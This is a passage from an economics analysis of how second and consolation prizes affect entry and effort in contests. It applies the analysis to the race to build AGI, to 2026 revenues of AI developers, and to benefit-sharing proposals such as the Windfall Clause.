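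The payments explain much of this. A student who solves x problems earns $0.40x from the piece rate and $20x/T from the proportional contest, where T is the total solved by the whole group. The proportional contest therefore pays more whenever T is below 50, regardless of the student's ability. A student who expects to solve 12 problems gives up $4.80 by entering the single-prize contest, and needs at least a 24% chance of beating all three rivals to break even. Consistent with this, a student's piece-rate score strongly predicted entry into the single-prize contest but had no effect on entry into the proportional one.

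An ordinary second prize might have attracted many of the same students. In the superstar groups, the best rival had solved 22 problems on average, and the other two only about six each. The average student had solved 9.6, so would usually have come second. For such a student, a second prize of $6 would have been worth more than the piece rate if the chance of winning it was at least two in three.

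However, newcomers are not always the weakest people available. Vandegrift, Yavas and Brown (2007), in *Incentive effects and overcrowding in tournaments*, also offered a choice between a piece rate and a tournament. They kept the total prize money constant and compared a single prize with prizes for the top three. More people entered when second and third place paid, but the gap in ability between entrants and those who stayed out was wider.

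This doesn't have to mean that the newcomers were better than the people who would have entered anyway. Suppose four people with an average score of 12 enter for a single prize, while four others with scores of 11, 8, 7 and 6 stay out. If adding second and third prizes brings in the person who scored 11, the entrants' average falls slightly, to 11.8, but the average of those who stay out falls from 8 to 7. The gap between the two averages grows because the newcomer was the best of those outside. That would fit Deng and Li's result that second prizes appeal most to contestants of middling ability. Someone who expects to come last gains nothing from a second or third prize but does gain from a proportional one, which may be why Cason and colleagues found a stronger response among weaker contestants.

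In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik ran an experiment in an online labour market. They invited workers who had completed a first survey to come back and propose questions that would reveal whether survey-takers were paying attention. Some competed for one prize of $100 and others for ten prizes of $10. A panel of fellow workers judged half of the contests, and people who regularly commission surveys judged the rest. Workers were more likely to take part when there were ten prizes, and also when fellow workers were the judges.

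Bol and colleagues attribute both effects to uncertainty about what the judges will like. A slow runner knows that third place is out of reach, so a third prize makes no difference. But when a panel judges ideas by its own taste, almost anyone can hope to finish in the top ten. If this explanation is right, prizes for lower places in such contests should attract people of all abilities. The results cover how many people took part and how good the ideas were, so they don't show whether the extra participants were weaker.

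All three experiments found more entry when the organiser paid more than one contestant. Only Cason and colleagues traced the increase to weaker contestants, and they used a prize that paid even the contestant in last place.

### Taking part but giving up

Some contestants enter a contest but hardly try. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, tested the theory that, when contestants' abilities are private information, effort rises smoothly with ability and even weak contestants do a little. Their subjects' effort matched the theory on average, but the less able did little or nothing and the more able worked harder than predicted. The experiment measured effort, not entry, but an organiser who wants work from everyone gets little or no more from these dropouts than from people who never entered.

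Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, lists half a dozen other studies with a similar pattern. In one of them, Sbriglia and Hey (1994) ran experiments on research races and found that players who were ahead invested more to make sure of winning, while players who were behind dropped out.

Müller and Schotter suggested loss aversion as the reason, and Mermer worked out how it would produce both groups. Suppose a contestant has some chance of winning €100 and otherwise gets nothing. The expected disappointment is greatest when the chance is 50%, because the result is then most uncertain. By working a little harder, a weak contestant moves closer to 50% and expects more disappointment, while a strong one moves further above 50% and expects less.

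If θ, the measure of loss aversion used earlier, is 0.5, raising a weak contestant's chance of winning from 10% to 11% adds €1 to expected winnings but also about €0.40 of expected disappointment, so the improvement is worth about €0.60. Raising a strong contestant's chance from 90% to 91% adds €1 and removes about €0.40 of expected disappointment, so it is worth about €1.40. If θ is above 1, the weakest contestants make no effort at all.

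In Mermer's model, an additional prize gives contestants who would otherwise drop out a reason to try, while strong contestants try less hard because the top prize is smaller. When effort costs are linear, a single prize produces the most total effort if contestants are not loss-averse, but several prizes can produce more if they are. Several prizes are more likely to do better when contestants are more loss-averse or closer in ability, and when more of them compete for the same number of prizes.

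Loss aversion fits the pattern, but other explanations might too, such as contestants misjudging their chances. Mermer cites some independent support for loss aversion from Gill and Prowse (2012), who found that subjects doing real work in a contest were averse to losses relative to what they had expected to win.

Nor do weak contestants always give up, as Riyanto and colleagues' experiment with cheap low bids showed.

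### Total effort and the quality of the work

In Cason and colleagues' experiment, students solved 1,509 problems in the proportional contests, 40% more than the 1,077 solved in the winner-take-all contests. Entrants don't seem to have worked harder, since individual scores did not differ significantly between the two types of contest. The increase came from 44 additional entries, which added an average of just under ten problems each, compared with 12.7 per entrant in the winner-take-all contests.

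Most of the gain disappears if the total includes problems that students solved for the piece rate after declining to compete, which makes the totals 2,580 and 2,517. The shared prize mainly moved work into the contest from outside it. That is still valuable to a charity that wants more people working on a particular disease, but much less so to an employer whose staff would otherwise have done other useful work.

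Strong students didn't ease off when they had to share the prize, which is a little surprising. Perhaps five minutes of addition is too short for anyone to bother holding back. When everyone had to compete, average scores were also almost identical, at 13.4 for the single prize and 13.6 for the shared one.

People can adjust more easily when effort takes the form of money. In *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes* (2016), Allison, Lepore and Shafran had 138 students at California Polytechnic State University bid in 40 rounds of all-pay auctions, with new random groups each round. Students could bid nothing but had no alternative to taking part, so the experiment measured only effort. The prizes were worth the same to every student, so in theory total bids should have matched the total prize money.

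| Contest | Total prize money, and predicted bids | Actual total bids |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, one prize of $8 | $8 | $10.22 |
| Three players, two prizes of $4 | $8 | $6.16 |
| Six players, two prizes of $8 | $16 | $21.25 |

Splitting the $8 prize reduced total bids by 40%, although the theory predicted no change. Six players competing for two prizes overbid by about as much as three competing for one, so having two prizes was not enough to prevent overbidding. Allison and colleagues conclude that people bid too much when prizes are scarce relative to the number of players.

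The overbidding came from people who bid almost the full value of the prize. With three players and one prize, 17% of bids were within 5% of the prize's value, compared with a predicted 3%. With two prizes, only 5% of bids were that high, compared with a predicted 22%. Players may have felt that with two prizes for three people they could win without much effort.

Experience reduced the overbidding but didn't remove it. The researchers estimated that total bids settled at about 1.2 times the prize money with one prize and 0.8 times with two. The statistical tests are limited because there were only three sessions of each type. Still, total bids relative to the prize money were lower in every session with two prizes for three players than in any of the other six sessions.

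These students were equally strong, so there were no discouraged weaker contestants for a second prize to encourage. When contestants differ in strength, dividing the prize money has sometimes raised total effort. Cason and colleagues cite a maze-solving experiment by Freeman and Gelber (2010), in which several prizes produced more total output than one. They also cite Zheng and Vukina (2007), who estimated that performance improved when an American poultry processor stopped paying its suppliers by rank in 1984 and began paying them in proportion to performance.

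Vandegrift and colleagues found the opposite. Performance was higher with a single prize, even among people who had chosen the piece rate and had no stake in the tournament. Part of this difference could come from a change in who was in each group. In the example above, when the person who scored 11 switches groups, the averages of both entrants and non-entrants fall, although nobody works any less. But such a switch cannot lower the overall average, and Vandegrift and colleagues conclude that a single prize gives stronger incentives.

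In Bol and colleagues' creative contests, ideas scored about 8% lower for novelty and creativity when there were ten prizes, but no lower for usefulness. Participants also put in less effort on average. Bol and colleagues interpret this as people trying less hard for small prizes, but the average would also fall if ten prizes attracted less committed participants and everyone else tried as hard as before.

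In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) report a field experiment with a large life sciences company that compared a single prize with the same money divided among the ten best innovations. The single prize led to significantly more novel work without reducing average output, and teams produced more under it. These results are about what participants produced, not who chose to enter.

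In both studies, dividing the money among ten winners made the work less novel, probably because a safe idea may be good enough for the top ten but seldom for first place. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' model, a single prize encourages larger gambles. Still, if ten prizes attract enough additional people, one of them may have the best idea even though the average idea is worse.

### Road races and online contests

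Outside the laboratory, people choose between contests with larger stakes, but researchers can rarely set the prizes. Azmat and Möller studied the prizes organisers chose for 368 men's road races in 2004 and 2005, most in the United States. Their model predicts that organisers who compete for participants will widen the gaps between prizes when luck matters more. They used distance as a measure of luck because longer races are harder to predict. Forecasts based on runners' past results correctly predicted the winner in 43% of races of up to 10 km, but only 20% of marathons and longer races.

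Prizes were slightly steeper in the long races. First prize was about 1.7 times second prize in races of up to 10 km and about 1.9 times in marathons. The difference hardly changed when Azmat and Möller accounted for the weather, total prize money and several other factors. Races of intermediate distance were about as predictable as short ones, and their prizes were not significantly steeper.

The direction of the effect fits the model better than its size does. In the model, organisers either pay a single prize or divide the money equally among several places, but real organisers typically paid less for each lower place, whatever the distance.

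Azmat and Möller acknowledge a rival explanation. In the labour tournament model of Lazear and Rosen (1981), an employer offers steeper prizes when luck matters more because workers would otherwise have too little reason to try. Azmat and Möller think this problem matters less in road running, where organisers mainly want famous runners to turn up. However, they could not get figures for the number of elite runners in each race, so their data show what organisers offered but not whether the offers attracted elite runners.

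Earlier research on road races suggests that prizes affect who enters. As Azmat and Möller report, Maloney and McCormick (2000) studied 115 races and found faster times where prizes were larger and more spread out. Lynch and Zax (2000) studied 135 races and also found faster times where there was more prize money, but concluded that better runners were choosing the richer races. Once they controlled for differences in runners' ability, prize money no longer affected times.

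The best contestants don't always enter the contest with the largest prize. Azmat and Möller (2018), in *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests*, modeled how contestants choose between contests and tested the model on 20 years of data on such choices. In the model, the best contestants all choose the largest prizes only if such contestants are few. As their number grows, some prefer a smaller prize and weaker opponents, and in extreme cases the contest with the smaller prize may attract the stronger field. A smaller prize can therefore attract strong contestants who want to avoid their equals, as well as weak ones who would otherwise have little chance.

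Entry is hard to study outside the laboratory because people who decide against entering usually leave no record. But websites can record who viewed a contest without entering. Kireyev (2020), in *Markets for ideas*, used records from a platform where companies such as Google and General Electric ask the public for ideas. The data cover 181 contests from 2011 to 2015 and 8,875 participants, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret to Successful Crowdsourcing Contests*. Kireyev used the platform's browsing data to estimate how many people had stayed out of each contest.

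Kireyev fitted a model of entry to these records and used it to simulate other ways of dividing the same prize money. Offering more prizes could improve the platform's results if it also limited how many one participant could win. Without a limit, a strong participant with several good ideas could presumably take several of the prizes, leaving weaker participants with little more chance of winning than before. Because the responses to the new prizes are simulated, the finding depends on how well the model describes real decisions.

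### From small prizes to large investments

In the theory, a risk-neutral contestant's decision to enter depends on the cost of entry relative to the prize. By that measure, Cason and colleagues' students faced a serious choice, even though a $20 prize is far smaller than an investment that could ruin a company. A student who expected to solve 12 problems had to give up the equivalent of about a quarter of the prize for a chance of winning it.

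The students tended to enter too readily. The researchers estimated that 36% of those who entered had higher expected earnings from the piece rate, while only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistakes. In the experiment reported in *Contests with entry fees*, people also took part more often than predicted when fees were high, and they bid more than predicted at every fee.

Careful investors might therefore respond differently to lower prizes, but it's hard to say in which direction. If people are too eager to enter winner-take-all contests in the laboratory, lower prizes would attract fewer additional people there than among investors who had worked out the odds. On the other hand, the students made the wrong choice in 31% of the proportional contests and only 14% of the winner-take-all ones, so some of the additional entry may have been a mistake that a professional would not make.

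Cason and colleagues' experiment also couldn't show a second prize reducing entry. In the three-firm example, a second prize did so when the marginal entrant often had no rivals, but the students in the experiment always faced three. Those rivals' scores were already on record, so one student's entry didn't make the contest more crowded for the others. In a real competition, newcomers reduce one another's chances, which would probably make the increase in entry smaller.

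Another difference is that Allison and colleagues gave each student $20 before the bidding and assured them that they would not lose any of their own money. People who risk their own money may bid more cautiously, and if losses weigh more heavily on them, more of the weaker contestants may drop out. The students could also learn from 40 rounds of bidding, whereas a company may make a very large investment only once.

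The road races involved professionals and larger sums. Men's prize money averaged about $23,000 in the longest races and reached $270,000 in one. But a runner who loses can enter another race a few weeks or months later. A company that builds a factory or a laboratory to compete for a prize may not get its money back for years, if at all. It also has to raise the money first, so it may have to stay out even when second place would pay enough to make entry worthwhile, like the New York architects who could compete only when they had other income.

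## The payoff for coming second in AI: a model and the market

A company that sets up an AI laboratory may lose its whole investment if it falls behind, or it may still make money from AI models that are not the best. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, Naudé and Dimitri discuss a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle any problem a human can. Their 2020 model of the race covers both possibilities, starting with a winner-take-all race and then adding a smaller payoff for partial success.

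### Why only the strongest team invests

Two teams are trying to build an AGI worth 1. If a team invests x units and its rival invests y, the team succeeds with probability

a·x/(b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. If b were 0, a team without a rival could get close to that best chance with a tiny investment. Each unit of investment costs c. Naudé and Dimitri call this an all-pay contest, but it works like a lottery contest in which there may be no winner.

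They assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of success, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. A team therefore keeps investing until it only just breaks even. This happens when the two teams' investments add up to

a/c − b

which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. If total investment goes any higher, the team makes a loss.

Suppose c is 1 and b is 0.2 for both teams, and the leader's ceiling is 0.5 and the rival's is 0.3. Their coefficients are then 0.3 and 0.1. The leader invests 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, so its expected income equals its cost. If the rival entered, its first units of investment would bring in only 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, per unit spent, and later units would bring in less, so it stays out.

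With more teams, it is still only the one with the highest coefficient that invests, unless several tie for first, in which case they can divide the investment between them in any way. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large, and they estimated at the time that about half a dozen could seriously compete. But the model predicts only one, and would predict six only if six teams tied exactly or some of them had different goals.

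In the ordinary lottery contest, Alder stopped investing while it still had a profit, which left some room for Cedar. In this model, the leader keeps investing until its profit is gone.

### Adding an intermediate prize

Naudé and Dimitri then suppose that a team that fails to build an AGI may still produce something useful, worth α. The probability of this has the same form as before, but a different upper limit, d. Both teams can receive α, so it depends on what a team produces rather than where it ranks. It is still a consolation prize, because a team has to compete to get it.

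The intermediate prize has the same effect on investment as raising the ceiling from a to a + αd. If α is 0.4 and d is 0.5 for both teams, the leader's ceiling in effect rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the rival's from 0.3 to 0.5. The leader's coefficient rises to 0.5 and the rival's to 0.3.

Naudé and Dimitri write that there will be more competitors if an intermediate result is possible, but their Corollary 2 doesn't support this. The team with the highest coefficient is still the only one that invests, though it invests more. In the example, the leader's investment rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and its chance of building an AGI rises from 30% to 36%. The rival would get back 0.71 for each unit it spent, up from 0.6, so it still wouldn't invest.

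An intermediate prize can lead a team to invest when none otherwise would. If the leader's ceiling were only 0.15, its coefficient would be negative and it would invest nothing. Adding 0.2 for the intermediate result would make investment worthwhile for the leader, but it would not bring in a second team.

An intermediate prize can also replace one team with another. Suppose the rival has a ceiling of only 0.1 but pays 0.4 for each unit of investment. The prize raises the rival's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.55 and the leader's from 0.3 to 0.5, so the cheaper team replaces the leader. The chance of an AGI then falls from 30% to 7%, because the remaining team is mostly good at producing the intermediate result. Naudé and Dimitri expect an intermediate prize to make AGI more likely, but under their formulas this holds only if the leading team stays in the lead.

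### How the rival can enter

Naudé and Dimitri also consider a leader that maximises profit while its rival still maximises its chance of success. Such a leader invests less, and both teams may then take part. (At one point they state this the wrong way round, but their Proposition 2 is clear.) They don't combine this case with the intermediate prize, so the following results are derived here from their two sets of formulas.

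With the same numbers as before and no intermediate prize, a leader that maximises profit invests 0.116. The rival could now get back 0.95 for each unit it spent, so it only just stays out. With the intermediate prize, the leader would invest 0.174 if it were alone. The rival would then get back 1.34 for each unit, so it enters and keeps investing until it breaks even. The leader cuts back in response, and they end up investing 0.143 and 0.157.

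| Goals of the teams | Intermediate prize | Leader invests | Rival invests | Chance of an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise chance of success | No | 0.300 | 0 | 30% |
| Both maximise chance of success | Yes | 0.500 | 0 | 36% |
| Leader maximises profit | No | 0.116 | 0 | 18% |
| Leader maximises profit | Yes | 0.143 | 0.157 | 24% |
| Both maximise profit | Yes | 0.166 | 0.062 | 24% |

In the fourth row, the weaker team invests more than the leader because it is willing to give up all its profit for a better chance of success, and the leader isn't. If the weaker team maximised profit, as the leader does, it would still enter, but it would invest only 0.062 and expect to make about 0.01.

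In the fourth row, the intermediate prize lowers the leader's expected profit from 0.068 to 0.057, because the leader gains less from the prize than it loses from the rival's entry.

When b and c are the same for both teams and the leader maximises profit, the rival enters if

a₂² > a₁·b·c

where a₁ and a₂ are the leader's and the rival's ceilings, with any intermediate prize included. Without the prize, this compares 0.09 with 0.10, so the rival narrowly misses. With it, the comparison is 0.25 with 0.14. An intermediate prize worth only about 5% of an AGI would have been enough.

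But a first prize about 11% larger would also have brought the rival in, without any intermediate prize. In the ordinary lottery contest, the size of a single prize didn't affect who competed. It matters here because the research is difficult, so a team has to invest a fair amount before it has much chance of succeeding. An observer couldn't tell from a second team's entry alone which prize had attracted it.

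### Second prizes, taxes and public purchases

Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments pay for intermediate results by buying AI systems that fall short of AGI. In an article for UNU-MERIT, a United Nations research institute, Naudé argued that these purchases would lead competing groups to invest more, cooperate more and compete less intensely.

The model supports the claim about investment, which rises in every case in the table. It doesn't support the claim about cooperation, because its teams have no way to cooperate. Nor does the prize seem to make competition less intense. It makes a single team invest more when both maximise their chance of success, and turns a one-team race into a two-team race when the leader maximises profit. Naudé and Dimitri also write that a second prize may reduce the number of teams that can afford to take part, which is hard to reconcile with their statement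 that it brings in more.

Naudé and Dimitri's other main proposal is to tax whoever builds an AGI, at a higher rate the less friendly the AGI is to human interests. This does reduce investment. In the example, a 60% tax would stop the leader from investing at all, and 34% would be enough to stop the rival even if it had no competitor. At very high rates, as they acknowledge, the tax amounts to nationalising the AGI. The government would also have to measure how friendly an AGI is before teams decide how much to invest, or at least make a believable promise about how it will measure this.

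The tax and the intermediate prize work against each other, because in Naudé and Dimitri's formulas a tax has the same effect as a negative intermediate prize. In the example, a 40% tax would exactly cancel the prize's value to the leader, but not to the rival, who counts more on the intermediate result and less on the AGI. If the leader maximises profit and the government adopts both policies, the leader invests 0.091 and the rival 0.089. Two almost equal teams would then race, whereas only one would have raced with neither policy.

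Public purchases may still be useful for other reasons. Naudé and Dimitri want governments to use them to improve coordination and transparency, help pay for research on friendly AGI, and spread knowledge about AI. A government could also avoid giving outsiders a reason to join the race by agreeing in advance to buy only from firms already in it, rather than offering to buy any system that meets a certain standard. The model can't show which approach is safer because it doesn't include how much care teams take. It is relevant to safety only through the separate argument that a race with more teams is more dangerous.

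### What developers below first place earn

No developer has yet built an AGI that dominates all other AI systems, so everything developers now earn counts as an intermediate prize in the model. Customers were paying this prize before any government offered to, and most of the money goes to the highest-earning developers.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the figure for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at about $70 billion in November, and the value of each company at around $1.2 trillion. OpenAI, in second place, therefore had about 86% as much run-rate revenue as Anthropic. Prizes fell much more steeply from first place to second in the road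 races that Azmat and Möller studied.

It wasn't clear in advance whether OpenAI or Anthropic would be second. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and that it had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic therefore overtook a rival that had been much larger. A developer in second place may be staying in the race for a chance at first place, rather than because second place pays well.

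The position of the next developer down is already less clear. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, had AI revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Its capital spending on AI that quarter was more than twice its AI revenue.

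Only some of that revenue is a reward for building models. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. A company that had never trained a model could also lease out its data centres, so lease income belongs in the outside payoff, along with anything else SpaceX could have earned without joining the race. The consolation prize can include only what SpaceX earns because it has its own models, such as Grok subscriptions.

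Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, earn far less, but a much larger share of their revenue comes from their own models. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported that Z.ai's revenue was $142 million in the first half of 2026, five times that of a year earlier, and that its net loss was $307.7 million. Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research and development. MiniMax had revenue of about $117 million and, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), a net loss of $358 million.

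| Developer | Period | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | $6.8 billion |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | about $5.8 billion |
| SpaceX (AI business only) | July to September 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| Z.ai | January to June 2026 | $24 million |
| MiniMax | January to June 2026 | $20 million |

The figures cover different periods, which exaggerates the gap because revenue is growing so fast. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put its recurring revenue at more than $800 million a year in August, or about $67 million a month. That was still a little over 1% of what Anthropic was reportedly earning at the end of July.

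The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax both reported smaller net losses than a year earlier. But their adjusted losses, which leave out some accounting items, grew by 12% at Z.ai and 111% at MiniMax, according to *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a comparison of their half-year reports in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The newspaper concludes that profit is still a long way off.

Both companies now earn most of their revenue by charging customers for each use of a model over the internet. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told 北京商报 that this kind of revenue depends almost entirely on the model's ability. The entrepreneur Li Di pointed out that each answer uses computing power and electricity, so costs rise with sales, unlike in most software businesses. A developer with a weaker model therefore has to charge less and cannot count on sales volume to make up the difference.

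### A second prize that goes mostly to the leader

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, both teams can be equally good at producing the intermediate result. The market figures suggest that the leaders are much better at making money from such results, and this advantage can reverse the effect on entry.

Suppose that the leader in the earlier example maximises profit and still expects up to 0.2 from the intermediate prize, while the rival expects only 1% as much. The entry condition then compares 0.091 with 0.14, whereas without the prize it compared 0.09 with 0.10. The rival is further from entering because the prize makes the leader invest more and gives the rival almost nothing. To enter, the rival would have to expect at least 37% of what the leader expects from the prize.

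These percentages come from invented numbers, so they can't show which real developers should stay out. Z.ai and MiniMax compete even though their revenue is a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. They may have lower costs, have customers whom the American companies can't easily reach, or expect to catch up. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that growth in the AI market raises the payoff for every developer. If nearly all the growth goes to the top two, that growth may discourage weaker developers from entering.

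### Payment in shares

Stock market investors have rewarded some runners-up far more generously than customers have. Z.ai sold shares at HK$116.20 in January 2026. On 1 September they traded at HK$1,230, more than ten times the offering price, although the company was losing about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

The rewards were very unequal even between these two companies. *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Z.ai was worth 4.6 times as much as MiniMax with only 1.2 times the revenue, and attributes the difference to Z.ai's stronger models. If that is right, investors pay more for a higher rank even well below first place, and moving up one position among the runners-up can be worth more than a large increase in sales.

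Shareholders can't collect much of this money yet. According to 虎嗅网, about 40% of Z.ai's original shares and the core holdings of MiniMax insiders can't be sold until January 2027. When some other shares became available for sale in July, MiniMax's price fell by 18% on the first day. The payoff for coming second therefore depends partly on how many founders and early backers try to sell at the same time.

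Money that a company raises from investors is closer to an entry fee than to a prize. Investors pay it on the company's behalf, in the hope of a prize later. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the French developer had raised €3 billion, in a deal that valued it at more than €21 billion. The valuation reflects what those investors thought the company's prospects were worth in September 2026, and they may be wrong.

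Some of the money was public. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg was among the new investors, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, an existing shareholder, invested again. A state may accept a lower return in exchange for having a developer in its own region, and the difference would then be a payment that only a developer in that region could receive. But a state that buys shares at the same price as private investors isn't necessarily giving the company anything, and the announcement does not include the size of either stake or the reasons for it.

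Mistral's customers seem to be paying for something similar. The company sells what it calls sovereign AI, which lets companies and governments keep control of their data, their models and the computers that run them. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, describes how Mistral began as a direct competitor of OpenAI and lost ground to American and Chinese developers because it had less computing power and money. According to the article, it then grew by selling independence from them. Customers who want that independence may value the best European model more than a better American one, which would make Mistral the leader of a smaller market and more secure than a distant runner-up in the large one.

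### Did the prospect bring anyone in?

These figures show that developers below first place can earn revenue, attract investment and sometimes make their shareholders rich, but not that any developer entered because of this. Establishing that would require knowing what founders and investors expected when they started, or comparing would-be developers who faced similar costs and odds of winning but different payoffs for losing.

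The timing complicates the claim that the prospect of a second prize led these companies to enter. Mistral started in 2023, three years before its latest funding round, and apparently aimed at first to compete directly with OpenAI. If it found its market for sovereign AI only after falling behind, that market explains how it survived but not why it entered. MiniMax also changed course, earning most of its revenue from businesses and software developers in the first half of 2026, after earning most of it from consumers a year earlier. Founders could have foreseen in a general way that they would find something to sell, but that is very different from being promised a second prize.

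The first prize was also growing. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. In the model, a much smaller increase in the first prize was enough to make the rival enter. A laboratory founded in 2026 might therefore be a response to the rewards for winning, the rewards for losing, or both, and its founders may not know which.

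There is better evidence that the payoff for coming second affects whether developers stay in the race. A developer that has fallen behind faces a new entry decision with each generation of models, since what it spent on earlier ones is gone whether or not it continues. Z.ai increased its research spending by 34% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue rose fivefold. Mistral plans to use its new money to expand its frontier research and buy more computing power. In both cases, a business built on models that weren't the best in the world is helping to pay for an attempt at better ones.

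In the theory, a second prize matters only because it raises the expected payoff. Revenue from a second-best model also funds further work, so it can keep a laboratory in the race even if it doesn't change anyone's view of whether competing is worthwhile. Investors may be more willing to lend or invest when the laboratory has customers, because it would still have some value if it never caught up.

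An estimate of what a newcomer can expect also has to include the laboratories that failed, because counting only the survivors overstates the payoff for coming second. Z.ai and MiniMax publish half-year reports because they survived long enough to go public. A laboratory that ran out of money before then has no share price. Suppose that five laboratories spend $1 billion each, four close with nothing to sell, and the fifth ends up worth $4 billion. The survivor's backers have quadrupled their money, but the backers of all five together have lost a fifth of theirs.

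A larger company may buy a laboratory that has fallen behind, or license its models and hire its staff, leaving little of the original business. The price may return the investors' money, with something extra for the founders, so it can be a consolation prize for the people who took the risk. But the laboratory then stops competing as a separate developer. The prospect of such a sale could attract new laboratories while each completed sale removes one, and if these effects balanced, a count of active developers at a single date would show neither. An investor who expects a buyer is also relying on the leaders to keep wanting more staff and technology, which is not guaranteed. A deliberate scheme for sharing the gains from AI could make the payoff more certain, provided that a developer had to compete to receive it.

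## Who is paid under a benefit-sharing promise, and what that does to entry

A promise to share the gains from AI could cover developers that competed and lost, everyone in the world, or only developers that agreed not to compete. The winner might give up the same amount in each case, but the effects on entry would be very different.

### Three ways to share the same money

Suppose the first developer to build an advanced AI system earns 100. An outsider has a 5% chance of winning and would have to spend 8 to compete. If the winner keeps everything, entering is worth 5 − 8, or −3, so the outsider stays out. Now suppose the winner has to give up 20.

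If four losing entrants share the 20, each receives 5. The outsider can then expect 5% of 80 plus 95% of 5, which is 8.75. That leaves 0.75 after costs, so it enters.

If everyone shares the 20, the outsider receives the same dividend whether or not it competes. Only the smaller first prize affects its decision, and entering is worth 4 less than staying out. If the 20 is instead split among four outsiders for staying out, each also gives up 5 by entering, so the difference is 9.

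The table shows how much better or worse off an outsider would be if it entered, including one with a 10% chance of winning.

| Who receives the 20 | 5% chance of winning | 10% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the winner keeps 100) | −3 | 2 |
| Four losing entrants | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | −4 | 0 |
| Four outsiders that refrain | −9 | −5 |

The entry condition then becomes

p(V − S) + (1 − p)L − C ≥ R

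where p is the chance of winning the first prize V, C combines the entry cost and the cost of effort, and S is what the winner gives up. L is the payment to a losing entrant and R is the payment for staying out. A dividend for everyone would appear on both sides, so it cancels.

Only L is a consolation prize. In the example, the four losing entrants would have to share at least 16 for the weaker outsider to enter. Even 20 would not be enough if a fifth loser had to be paid, because each would then get 4 and the outsider would expect to lose 0.2.

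Cash paid to everyone cancels out of the decision to enter, but some other shared benefits do not. Dennis and colleagues also consider sharing access to finished AI systems and the resources for building them, such as computing power. Suppose everyone receives computing power that would save a developer 5 but has no other use. The weaker outsider's cost falls from 8 to 3, so it enters, because entering is now worth 4 − 3 = 1 and staying out is worth nothing. If it could sell the computing power for 5, staying out would be worth 5, and it would again be 4 better off outside.

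### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. The size of the donation would depend on the developer's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the paper's example, a developer owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

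The Windfall Clause gives the example of a developer that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is forecast to be $268 trillion. The developer would owe about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. World output is now well over $100 trillion, so payments would start at annual profits of somewhat more than $100 billion. That is more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026.

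The developer would pay the money to separate bodies that distribute it for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether countries should receive equal amounts or amounts proportional to their populations, and whether poorer countries should get more. Under any of these rules, a losing developer would not qualify for a share by having competed, and its staff and home country would receive just as much if it had never existed.

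The clause therefore pays everyone, and it discourages entry slightly by reducing the first prize. If the winner gives up just under 10%, the weaker outsider's expected loss from entering rises from 3 to about 3.5.

However, a promise that pays nothing to rivals could still attract one, because only developers that sign have to pay. A newcomer that doesn't sign can still win the full 100, and investors may prefer to back it for that reason. If the signatories then had less money to spend and the newcomer's chance of winning rose from 5% to more than 8%, it would enter.

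O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this concern is valid. They suggest that signatories pay in shares instead of cash and be able to raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. Paying in shares makes little difference by itself, because a company that owes cash can raise it by selling shares, and one that has issued shares can buy them back.

Putting new investors first would protect them, but it could also leave the clause with little effect. If a start-up signs when it has 80 shares and later issues 720 that are exempt, the clause would apply to only a tenth of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives.

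### A race with a fixed number of firms

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether competing developers would want to sign a windfall clause. Each firm decides how much care to take, but the number of firms is fixed, so the model doesn't show how the clause affects entry. Its payoffs can still be used to work out the likely direction of the effect.

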